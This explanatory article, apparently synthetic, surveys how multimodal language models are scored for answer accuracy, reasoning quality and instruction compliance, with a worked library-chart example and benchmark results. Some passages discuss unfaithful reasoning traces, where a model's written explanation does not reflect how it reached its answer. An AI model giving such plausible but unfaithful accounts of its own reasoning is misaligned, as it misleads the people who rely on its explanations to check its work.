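# Evaluating reasoning quality separately from answer accuracy in multimodal language models

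## What are the three scores, and why keep them apart?

A multimodal language model is an AI system that takes text and images, and sometimes video or audio, and replies in text. People use these models to read charts, work through illustrated science problems and answer questions about medical scans. Developers compare them mainly by answer accuracy, the share of test questions whose final answer is correct. The final answer is the part of a response that settles the question, such as an option letter, a number or a diagnosis.

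Accuracy measures only the final answer. A model can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning, reason well but make a mistake at the end, or do both well but ignore what the user asked for. Some evaluators therefore give three scores: one for the final answer, one for the reasoning, and one for instruction compliance, which is whether the response meets the request's explicit requirements, such as format, length or required content. This practice is far from universal. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) observes that even tests described as measuring "graduate-level reasoning" often in effect measure answer accuracy.

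### From image to answer

A language model works on tokens, small units of text that it handles as lists of numbers, so an image has to become tokens first. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, which has three parts. A vision encoder E turns the image I into a series of visual tokens. A projector P converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes P(E(I)) and the text of the question as input.

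The encoder first divides the picture into small squares. In OpenAI's guide to image inputs, these are 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels needs 1,024 of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers a family of downloadable models, most of which cap the visual tokens for one image at between 70 and 1,120, depending on the setting. These limits matter for tasks that depend on small visual differences. OpenAI recommends its "original" detail setting for such tasks, and warns that its models struggle with precise locations, may give only approximate counts, and may misread graphs whose lines differ in colour or style.

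The language model writes its output one token at a time. Many current models begin with a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought: the written steps a model produces before or alongside its final answer. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, put the whole process in one line:

r, a = M(I, p, q)

The model M receives the image I, a prompt p that asks for reasoning first, and the question q. It produces the trace r and the final answer a. The trace can influence the answer because the model conditions on r when it generates a. But the procedure does not guarantee that a follows from r, or that r includes everything that influenced a.

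Evaluators often cannot see r. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary, which a different model writes, but newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe much the same arrangement, with summaries on request. Downloadable models are more open, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full trace of one such family. An evaluator who scores a summary is partly scoring the model that wrote it, since the summary may omit a mistake in the trace or make muddled reasoning look clear. Asking a model to show its working in the reply only partly solves this, because the result is an explanation written for a reader, and Anthropic notes that several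 of its models may refuse requests for their internal reasoning.

### Four responses to one chart

Suppose a bar chart shows how many books a town library lent in four months: 40 in January, 55 in February, 30 in March and 65 in April. The bars have no printed numbers, so a reader has to judge their heights against the axis. A user asks a model, "How many more books did the library lend in its busiest month than in its quietest? Answer in one sentence and name the bars you used." The correct answer is 35. The instruction in the second sentence applies to the reply, which comes after the model's reasoning trace.

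| Response | Reasoning trace | Reply | Final answer | Sound steps | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | April is tallest, at 65. March is shortest, at 30. 65 − 30 = 35. | The library lent 35 more books in April than in March. | Correct | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| B | April is tallest, at 70. March is shortest, at 35. 70 − 35 = 35. | The library lent 35 more books in April than in March. | Correct | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
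| C | April is tallest, at 65. March is shortest, at 30. 65 − 30 = 25. | The library lent 25 more books in April than in March. | Wrong | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| D | April is tallest, at 65. March is shortest, at 30. 65 − 30 = 35. | The difference is 35 books. That is more than half of what the library lent in its busiest month. | Correct | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Answer accuracy is the number of final answers that match the key divided by the number of questions, which here is 3/4, or 75%. The reasoning column shows how many steps are true and follow from what came before, which is one of several ways to score a trace. The last column shows how many of the two requirements are met, using a single sentence and naming the bars.

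Responses A and B tie on accuracy, but B misreads both bars by five books and is right only because the two errors cancel. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) calls this the lucky guess problem. The errors may not cancel on the next chart. Response C ranks last on accuracy, but it reads the chart correctly and would have been right with a calculator.

Each score informs a different decision. Accuracy matters for deciding whether to use the answer, so someone who only needs the number can take it from A, B or D. The reasoning score matters to someone who wants to check the answer. A librarian who compares A's trace with the chart finds each bar at the stated height, but in B's trace she finds two mistakes and has reason to distrust the model's other readings. Compliance matters when the output has to fit a particular use. If a program pastes the reply under the chart as a one-line caption, everything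 in D's reply is true, but it spoils the layout and leaves out the months.

The scores also point to different repairs. A model that misreads bars needs a sharper image or a better vision encoder, one that fails at subtraction needs a calculator, and one that ignores an instruction needs a clearer prompt or more training. Nwadike and colleagues' main complaint about accuracy is that it gives little help in finding out what went wrong in a particular solution.

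Responses like B and C turn up in real tests. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in Turkish, found that some models reached the correct answer through fundamentally flawed reasoning, while others set up the right logic and then chose the wrong option. On PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, Qwen3-VL-Flash answered 89% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 100%. When a language model graded their written reasoning for conciseness and clarity, the two models' scores differed by about 54 points. Those grades measure how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, so correct but long-winded reasoning can score poorly.

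Compliance already has its own tests, and Google DeepMind reports results on two of them, IFEval and IFBench, alongside its accuracy results. The smallest Gemma 4 model scored 94.6 on IFEval and the largest scored 98.9. On MMMU Pro, which tests models with questions about images, they scored 44.2 and 76.9. So a model can follow simple instructions almost perfectly and still get most image questions wrong. The IFEval scores are probably close partly because the test is easy, since the same two models scored 38.0 and 76.0 on IFBench.

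Scoring a trace without regard to the answer takes more care. *CogniRoute* (2026), a project on how models use social evidence from several media, uses a language model as its grader, meaning the person or model that assigns a score. The grader's prompt includes a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and an instruction not to judge whether the final answer is correct. A score of 1 requires concrete observations from the right medium and a clear link from them to the answer. However, the grader still sees the final answer and may score the trace higher if it recognises that answer as correct.

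### What "reasoning quality" runs together

The reasoning score is the hardest of the three to define because the term covers at least four properties. Soundness means that each step of a trace is true and follows from what came before. Visual grounding means that the image supports what the trace says about it. Faithfulness means that the trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Usefulness means that the trace helps its reader understand, check or act on the answer. A trace can have any one of these properties without the other three, as some further, rather contrived responses to the library chart show.

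First, a trace can be sound and still fail in other ways. Suppose the picture cuts off the April bar at 50, and a caption in the prompt gives the difference as 35. The model copies 35 from the caption, then writes four pages of algebra using the true figures, 65 and 30, which it learned from the library's published statistics. Every step is true and follows from the last, so the trace is sound. But the picture does not support the figure of 65, the algebra did not produce the answer, and the trace is too long for any reader to get through.

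A trace with only visual grounding might correctly describe four blue bars, with April on the right and March the lowest, and then conclude that the gap is 50. The conclusion does not follow from the description, the model actually took 50 from an example earlier in the prompt, and nothing in the trace helps the reader check the number.

A model might misread March as 20, subtract 20 from 65 and get 55. If it relies on both mistakes and records them exactly, but in a shorthand that nobody else can decode, its explanation is faithful but neither correct nor readable. A correct but unfaithful explanation is easier to overlook. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that this can occur if the model reached the same conclusion by a different route from the one it explains.

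A trace can be useful even when much of it is wrong. Suppose a trace includes advice to lay a ruler across the tallest and the shortest bar and read both off the left-hand axis, but gives the values as 80 and 60 and the gap as 35. Both readings and the subtraction are wrong, and the model's answer came from the caption. A reader who follows the advice will still know within seconds whether to accept 35.

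The literature does not use these words consistently. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that "faithfulness" most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to grounding and soundness, and only sometimes means a true account of the model's internal process. *RPTS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) gives each step a "faithfulness" score, but for most steps the grader judges whether the premises support the conclusion, which is soundness. Lee and Hockenmaier use "utility" to mean that a step contributes to reaching the correct answer, which it can do without helping any reader. Two "faithfulness" scores from different papers may therefore measure different things, and comparing them requires checking how each paper defines the term.

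Researchers call a convincing explanation plausible, and plausibility is different from all four properties. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists persuasion as one purpose of explanation, along with learning, checking, teaching and assigning blame. Whether an explanation is useful depends on the reader's purpose. The ruler advice is enough for a reader who only wants to verify this answer, but predicting the model's next answer requires a faithful trace.

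Faithfulness is also harder to observe than the other properties. A grader who has the chart can check soundness and grounding directly, but nobody can directly observe what led the model to its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers therefore rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. If an experimenter changes April's value to 75 in response A's trace, a model that depends on its trace should now answer 45.

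### When accuracy is enough

Separate scoring takes extra work, and for some tasks it adds nothing. If only the answer matters and there is an easy, reliable way to check it, a bad trace does no harm. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing how the solver got there.

The extra scores can also add noise. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks of a trace, such as redoing the arithmetic, and treat a grader using a written scale as a fallback that gives weaker evidence. Some judgements, unlike marking an option letter against a key, are subjective however carefully the scale is worded. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a trivial step stating that a part of something is present in that thing. One group of annotators marked the step as necessary to the reasoning, and another marked it as unnecessary.

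Asking for a trace can change how well a model performs. Jin and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step ones, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, which newer ones have since replaced. Reasoning first raised average performance by 6.1% in mathematics and 4.9% on questions about several images, but lowered it by 4.8% in counting objects and 4.6% in locating them. On counting and locating tasks, an evaluator who requires a trace may therefore see worse performance than users would.

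A reasoning score might mostly repeat what accuracy already shows. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), which scored multimodal solutions to science and mathematics problems step by step, found consistently higher step scores where the final answer was correct. The paper presents this as evidence that its scores are valid. It could also be a reason to save money and report accuracy alone. That may be reasonable for ranking models by their averages, but even a strong association across many solutions can have individual exceptions like response B.

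An evaluator can check a model's answers against an answer key, but a doctor asking about a new patient has no key. In its guide, OpenAI describes its models as unsuitable for interpreting specialised medical images such as CT scans. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 61.3% on MedXpertQA MM, a set of medical questions with images, but the doctor cannot tell from that score whether the answer on her screen is correct. If the trace names a finding and its location in the image, she can at least compare it with the scan.

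## How is a final answer marked correct?

Evaluators usually mark a final answer with a program that finds it in the response, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the answer key. The choices made at each step can change a model's measured accuracy even when its responses stay the same.

### Finding the answer

Responses often contain more than the answer. Suppose a model replies to the question about the library chart, "The gap is 35 books, more than half of April's 65." A rule that takes the last number as the answer will extract 65 and mark the response wrong.

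In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one model's saved responses to 1,319 text-only mathematics problems using three different rules for extracting the final answer. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%, because some responses had their final value elsewhere. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic. Verma recommends that evaluators publish their rule and check it against hand-labelled responses.

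A response also has to give its answer within the evaluator's length limit. With a limit of 256 tokens, the same model, Qwen3-8B, hit the limit on 59.2% of the problems and scored 51.55%. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%. In a separate run with its reasoning mode on, the reasoning trace used all 256 tokens and accuracy was 8.4%.

Evaluators often ask for a fixed format to make the answer easier to extract. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) used questions from Japan's radiology board examination and asked for a last line of the form "ANSWER: x". Many extraction programs have fallback rules for responses that ignore the requested format. The program in *Beyond Localization* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, removes the reasoning trace, looks for a tagged answer and, if there is none, takes the first 200 characters.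 If every rule fails, the response usually counts as wrong, although *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) at least records these failures separately from wrong answers.

### Comparing it with the key

The program next removes differences that should not affect the mark, such as capital letters or commas in numbers. *EffGen* (2026), a system for running small language models, rounds numbers to two decimal places and accepts a predicted answer p if it is close enough to the correct answer g:

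|p − g| < 0.01

A fixed tolerance like this works badly for some questions. It would reject 34.9 for the library chart, although nobody could read unlabelled bars that precisely, and it would accept 0.004 when the correct answer is 0.001. A tolerance set as a percentage of the correct value avoids both problems. For short text answers, *EffGen* has a fallback that accepts up to two single-character changes. This allows for typing errors, but on a medical question it would also accept "hypotension" for "hypertension".

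Exact matching works best when an answer can take only one form. All the answers in *OMHBench* (2025), a test that combines several media, are positive whole numbers. On a sample of 600 responses, exact matching, human markers and several model graders gave identical scores.

For questions about location, the answer is often a box around part of the image. Evaluators compare it with a reference box by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

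IoU = area of overlap / area of union

*MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the passing threshold at 0.5. Suppose the reference box is 10 units square, and the model's box is the same size but 3 units too far to the right. The overlap is 70 and the union is 130, so the ratio is 0.54 and the answer passes. If the box is 4 units off, the ratio is 0.43 and the answer fails.

Free-form answers have to be compared by meaning. *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a test on satellite and aerial images, converts the model's answer and the reference answer into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and accepts the model's answer if their similarity exceeds 80%. Experts helped choose that threshold, but answers that differ in one decisive word, such as "north" and "south", can still have similar embeddings.

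The alternative is to use a grader, as Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) did in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where Claude Opus 5 graded answers about what people infer from everyday images and videos. The grader receives the question, a reference answer, a list of required facts and the model's answer, but not the image, which keeps it from replacing the reference answer with its own reading of the scene. An answer that states a required fact and also contradicts it gets no credit for that fact.

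Model graders can come close to human marking overall. When human experts repeated 300 of the grader's evaluations for *MM-THEBench*, the resulting accuracy differed by less than 1%. However, comparing totals can miss mistakes that cancel out, and a grader may do worse than a simple rule. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used exact matching for multiple-choice questions after a human check found that a model grader gave too much credit on them.

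### Partial credit

Some answers are partly right. *MM-THEBench* sorts open-ended answers into matches, partial matches and mismatches, and gives half a mark for a partial match:

Accuracy = (matches + 0.5 × partial matches) / total answers

A score that gives half credit for partly correct answers can be mistaken for the percentage of correct answers, and very different performances can produce the same score. In *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of OpenBioLLM in neurology*, a text-only medical model diagnosed 3 of 25 cases correctly, 13 partly correctly and 9 wrongly. Its reported accuracy was (3 + 6.5)/25, or 38%, although only 12% of its diagnoses were fully correct. A model with 9 correct diagnoses, 1 partly correct and 15 wrong would also score 38%.

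The same ambiguity affects a common way of comparing models with doctors. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) gave 50 difficult scans to radiologists and five models, and awarded half a mark for a partly correct diagnosis. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 30% and board-certified radiologists scored 83%. The gap is large however the marks were earned, but GPT-5's 15 marks could come from 15 exact diagnoses, 30 partly correct ones or a mixture. The difference matters to doctors because a partly correct diagnosis may still lead to the wrong treatment.

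Guo and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it contains every required fact, which avoids half marks. This makes the percentage easier to interpret, but an answer with two of three facts scores the same as an answer with none. Publishing the number of full, partial and failed matches preserves the difference.

### Correcting for guessing

On multiple-choice questions, some correct answers are luck. If each question has m options, and a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is:

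a = k + (1 − k)/m

A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test will therefore score 0.6 + 0.4/4, or 70%. One in seven of its correct answers is a lucky guess. Turning the formula round gives an estimate of how much the model knows:

k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

For an accuracy of 70%, the formula gives 0.45/0.75, or 60%. This corrects only the average and does not identify which correct answers were guesses. It also assumes that the model guesses at random among all four options when it doesn't know the answer. If the model knows 60% of the answers and can rule out two options on each of the other questions, it will score 80% on average, and the formula will overestimate the share it knows as 73%.

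Free-form answers make guessing harder, but a question about whether a rower passed in front of or behind a boat has only two likely answers even if the test does not list them. Asking the question several times can expose such guesses. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra their 522 questions three times without the images or videos. It answered 67 correctly at least once, but only 4 correctly all three times.

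### Answering without the image

A model can also do much better than chance without looking at the image. For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test, researchers inspected 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini had answered correctly from text alone. In some, the text contained most of the decisive information, while in others the model could use subject knowledge or eliminate unlikely options.

Researchers measure how much a model's accuracy depends on images by running a test with and without them. Hirano and colleagues did this in April and May 2025 with 233 five-option radiology questions. The models had to choose an answer even when unsure, and the text-only prompt told them that they would get no images. OpenAI's o3 answered 168 questions correctly with images (72%) and 156 without (67%), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.126). Random choices would score about 19%. Gemini 2.5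 Pro was nearly as accurate as o3 with images (70%) but scored only 59% without them, so the ordinary accuracy score doesn't show how much more Gemini gained from the images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with images than without.

Given this comparison, o3's 72% is weak evidence of skill at reading scans. But o3 may still have used the scans, since a model can use an image to answer a question that it could also have answered from the text.

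Other tests have the same problem. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six image and video tests. Without the images and videos, the models kept on average 70–80% of their original accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test. Although it never received an X-ray, it outscored the leading multimodal models on new questions from the same test and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned from clues in the wording and structure of the questions.

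The instructions affect these comparisons. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. Scores from Hirano's text-only prompt may therefore understate how well the models could do without images.

Newer tests vary in how much they depend on the image. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models answered 35.5% of science questions correctly with images and 21.0% without, and only 9.2% of the text-only responses mentioned that a necessary image was missing. On the questions from *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without, though the prompt for the 6.6% run told the model not to guess, which probably lowered its score.

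Counting the questions that at least one of several models answers correctly without the image is less reliable, because some correct answers may be guesses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, or 46%. But if five models guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 76% of the time. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses a more informative design with four conditions: the full question, the image without the question text, the text without the image, and the answer options alone. If a model does well with only the options, the options contain clues.

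### Requiring the steps behind an answer

*MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes the marking by joining each of 2,138 existing questions to two new ones, one about something visible in the image and one about knowledge needed for the solution. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly, a measure the researchers call genuine accuracy. In one geometry example, GPT-4o answered the original question correctly but miscounted the triangles in the figure.

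| Who answered | Original question correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with images | 64.71% | 30.06% |
| GPT-4o without images | 52.97% | 8.07% |
| Qwen-VL-Max with images | 61.35% | 31.16% |
| Graduate students | 72.74% | 62.89% |
| Random guessing | 31.33% | 2.54% |

These models are now old, but the method still shows how much the marking rule matters. On the original questions, GPT-4o lost only 12 points without images, but under the stricter rule its score fell by nearly three-quarters.

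Scores drop in the last column partly because getting three questions right is harder than getting one right. With images, GPT-4o answered 63.26% of individual questions correctly. If its successes had been independent, it would have got all three right about 25% of the time, not far below its actual 30%. The same calculation gives 52% for the students, who reached 63%. Their correct answers occurred together more often than independence would predict. We would expect this from people who work from the facts to the solution, though differences in difficulty between questions could also contribute.

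### Questions with more than one defensible answer

All these methods assume that the answer key is right and that only one answer deserves credit. Those assumptions are often wrong for questions about emotions. Suppose a woman in a video smiles while saying in a flat voice that she is delighted with her present. If the correct answer in the key is "happy", a model that answers "disappointed" gets no marks, even though many viewers would agree with the model.

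*Beyond Accuracy* proposes dividing such questions into two groups. Evaluators would score accuracy as usual when the evidence is clear. When the face, voice and words conflict, they would score the quality of the reasoning, including its use of the available clues and whether the answer is among a set of plausible ones. This would stop penalising reasonable disagreement with the answer key, but it depends on sorting the questions well. If a question that is merely difficult is put in the second group, a model could get credit for a wrong answer by explaining it persuasively.

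Many evaluators remove ambiguous questions instead. Hirano and colleagues had no official answers to the radiology examination, so they kept only questions on which at least three radiologists agreed unanimously. Guo and colleagues kept 522 of 3,466 draft questions after three rounds of review, partly to remove ambiguous ones. Removing these questions makes the answer key more trustworthy, but the resulting accuracy does not cover cases on which experts disagree, which may be the ones where a doctor most wants a second opinion.

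### What a correct mark says about the reasoning

A correct answer is stronger evidence of sound reasoning when the model could not easily have reached it another way. A precise number that the model could not have found in the text is fairly good evidence that it read the image and calculated properly. A correct choice between two options is much weaker evidence. Neither result shows whether any particular step in the trace is sound.

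Developers also use these marks in training, to decide what a model should learn from. In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces from a stronger model and kept those that passed checks on their format and final answer. They later trained their model with a reward of 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format. This reward doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound, so with the right formatting, response B to the library chart would receive the same reward as response A, and training would reinforce B's two misreadings along with its correct answer.

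## How is compliance with instructions scored?

Evaluators score compliance by splitting a request into constraints and checking the response against each one. The request about the library chart has two constraints, that the reply be a single sentence and that it name the bars. A program can check some constraints, but a grader has to check the others.

### Programs and graders

A program can count words, search for a required or forbidden phrase, or test whether a reply is valid JSON, a text format that software can read. These checks give the same result every time, but they apply a literal rule that may only approximate what the user wanted. For example, a program that checks whether a reply names the bars by searching for "April" and "March" would fail a reply that calls them "the fourth bar and the third", and pass one that says "I looked at every bar except April and March". Even counting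 words depends on the language. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that counts words separated by spaces in English, but individual characters in Chinese.

Constraints on tone, audience or meaning need a grader. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) tested how well 16 multimodal models follow system messages, which are standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question, such as to explain the image to a five-year-old. GPT-5-Mini scored each reply's compliance from 0 to 1, and replies scoring at least 0.8 passed. GPT-5.4 passed 83.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.4%. With GPT-4o as the grader, GPT-5.4 passed 80.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 85.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded Claude Opus 4.7 higher than GPT-5.4. All three graders gave the much older LLaVA-1.5 less than 20%, so they can separate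 strong models from weak ones but may not reliably rank the strongest ones.

### Adding up the results

Evaluators usually report one of two totals:

Constraint-level compliance = constraints met / all constraints

Response-level compliance = responses that meet every constraint / all responses

The response-level total is stricter than the constraint-level one. Suppose every request has three constraints, and a model meets each one independently 90% of the time. Its constraint-level compliance is 90%, but the share of responses that meet all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. With ten constraints, that share would be 35%.

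In practice, failures on different constraints are not independent. *ComplexIF* (2026), a text-only test, found that most models pass about a third as often with three constraints as with one. A model that passes 41% of the time with one constraint would pass about 14% of the time with three. If failures were independent, it would pass only about 7% of the time, so the failures probably tend to occur in the same responses.

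MM-IFEval-Pro uses another measure, the share of constraints met in each response, averaged over all responses. Suppose one response meets its only constraint and another meets one of four. Constraint-level compliance is 2/5, or 40%, and response-level compliance is 50%. The MM-IFEval-Pro score is 62.5%, the average of 100% and 25%. A developer whose software rejects any response with a mistake needs the response-level figure, while the other two show more clearly whether a model is improving.

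### From text to images

The best-known compliance test, IFEval, dates from 2023 and contains no images. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing only in capitals. Results are usually reported as the share of constraints met and the share of responses that meet all their constraints. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports 80.9% and 75.1%, respectively, for Qwen3-8B without a reasoning trace.

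Later benchmarks added images. Xiao and colleagues describe MIA-Bench (2024) as a test of whether models can satisfy several layers of textual constraints when they write about an image. MM-IFEval (2025) combines constraints on a model's text with constraints that depend on perceiving the image.

He, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, object that a model can satisfy many such constraints without seeing the image. One MM-IFEval task asks the model to imagine that it took a photograph and explain why, in the style of a journal entry with a title, three paragraphs and bulleted lists. A model that never received the photograph wrote about a moment of stillness in a busy city, and He and colleagues say its reply fully satisfies the textual constraints. The printed reply lacks the bulleted lists, but their objection still holds because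 none of these requirements depends on what the photograph shows.

In January 2026 they published VC-IFEval, a set of 300 tasks with constraints that do depend on the image, such as describing only the objects in its upper-right quarter. GPT-4o grades each response in two ways. It judges whether the response meets the constraints, which gives the constraint-following accuracy (CFA). It also compares the response with one that the same model wrote without the image, and judges whether the image led to better compliance. This gives the image influence score (IIS). The final score averages the two over N tasks:

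S = (1/2N) × Σ (CFAᵢ + IISᵢ)

This formula penalises a model that ignores the image, but it makes the score harder to interpret. If both parts are 0 or 1, a response scores 0.5 either when it meets its constraints but is no better than the one written without the image, or when it breaks a constraint but improves on that version. The paper also describes CFA both as a pass or fail for each response and as the share of constraints met, which are different totals.

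Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, scored 57.3% on VC-IFEval, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 67.3%. Training on similar tasks raised the smaller model to 66.1%, but its MM-IFEval score rose only from 54.3 to 55.8. Human annotators confirmed 90% of the violations reported by He and colleagues' grader. This check used examples from the training data and did not measure how many violations the grader missed.

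MM-IFEval-Pro, from September 2026, uses a program instead of graders to check every constraint. It has 1,279 tasks in Chinese and English, with an average of three constraints each. The 52 types of constraint include word limits, required keywords, numbers of decimal places and palindromes. Most of these types are open to He and colleagues' objection, since a model can, for example, keep to a word limit without looking at the image.

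One group of tasks does require reading the image, because the user asks the model to transcribe an instruction printed in it. In one example, the printed instruction is to classify a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral. Qwen3-VL-8B replied "Negative" instead of copying out the whole instruction. The program accepts a transcription if its edit distance from the printed text is below 0.1. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, here scaled by length.

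Training on similar tasks raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score from 78.7% to 89.3% and InternVL3.5-8B's from 64.6% to 87.6%. On the older MM-IFEval, the same training raised each model's score by only about three points, so much of the gain seems specific to the new benchmark's types of constraint. The benchmark may also be easier than it looks, because Xiao and colleagues kept a task only if a model's trial response passed every check. This removed requests with contradictory constraints, but also reasonable ones that the model happened to fail.

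### Correct answers in the wrong format

Poor compliance can also lower a model's measured accuracy, because a marking program may fail to extract a correct answer. Xiao and colleagues trace some of these failures to format requirements that general tests don't state.

Their remedy is to state the required format in the request and check format and content separately. When the answer is a box around an object, one checker tests whether the coordinates follow the required layout and another whether the box is in the right place. When the answer is a number from a chart, one checker looks for the required wording and another compares the number with the correct answer.

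Suppose the question about the library chart ends, "Give the difference as a whole number after 'Answer:'."

| Reply | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: 35 | Pass | Pass |
| Answer: 25 | Pass | Fail |
| The library lent 35 more books in April than in March. | Fail | Pass, if the checker can find the number |

Marking the answer and the format separately lets an evaluator see that the model misread or miscalculated in one of the last two replies and ignored the format in the other. A single mark for the extracted answer would record both only as wrong.

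The last row depends on how the content checker finds the number. In Xiao and colleagues' chart questions, both checkers use the same search pattern, so a reply without "Answer:" fails both checks even if its number is right. This suits their purpose of training models to use the required format. An evaluator testing whether the model can read the chart needs a content checker that also recognises the 35 in an ordinary sentence.

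After Xiao and colleagues' training, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMMU, a test with questions about images from many academic subjects, rose from 62.6% to 64.0%. They suggest that easier answer extraction contributed to gains like this, but they do not measure how many answers were marked wrong because of their format. The benefit was also inconsistent, as InternVL3.5-8B's average on nine general tests fell slightly, from 63.7% to 63.4%.

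Stronger evidence comes from models trained on one task after another. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026), the multimodal model JanusPro's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell to 17.5 after training on image captions. As training continued on other tasks, the score recovered to within 0.6% of its peak. The model is unlikely to have lost and regained so much visual knowledge, and the paper suggests that caption training had damaged its instruction following. *CoIN* (2024) had similarly concluded that poor instruction following accounted for more of the drop in other multimodal models' scores than forgotten knowledge did.

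Adding instructions can also lower accuracy. Yeo and Kim report that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.1 on image questions with a default system message and 52.4 when the message contained extra constraints. But GPT-5-Mini, which gave these scores, was a strict grader. On the same constrained replies, GPT-4o gave an average of 70.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 75.9. Yeo and Kim do not report those two graders' scores for the default replies, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

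### Does reasoning weaken compliance?

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which does little to reward following other instructions. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two text-only models of similar size. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, averaged 52.0 on six tests of reasoning and knowledge, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 32.8. But on IFEval, which tests instruction following, the reasoning model scored 61.7 and the other scored 73.9.

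These models differ in more than their reasoning training, so the comparison may exaggerate how much that training reduces compliance. Ren and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself some reasoning training, which included examples of following instructions. Its average on the six tests rose to 34.9, and its IFEval score fell only to 72.3. Its score on FollowBench, another compliance test, fell more, from 55.1 to 49.4.

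They then tried to restore compliance through self-supervised training, which does not need a stronger model as a teacher. They added constraints to a request one at a time and collected a response at each stage. The response written after they added a constraint served as an example of meeting it, and the response from the previous stage served as an example of failing. They trained a small grader on these examples, then used it with programmed checks to reward the reasoning model for compliance. They also rewarded the model for correct answers to mathematics and science questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 71.7, while its average on the six other tests stayed at 52.0. So at least some of the lost compliance can be recovered without giving up reasoning performance.

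Having a model reason before it replies, as distinct from training it to reason, has mixed effects on compliance. Senthil Kumar ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning lowered response-level compliance on IFEval by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but it changed whether the reply passed on 10–20% of prompts. Compliance improved for constraints that require planning across the whole reply and fell for those that a single stray character can break, such as a ban on commas. Three of four Hunyuan models complied slightly more often overall with reasoning on. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) also found that Qwen3 models followed unconventional instructions better when they reasoned first.

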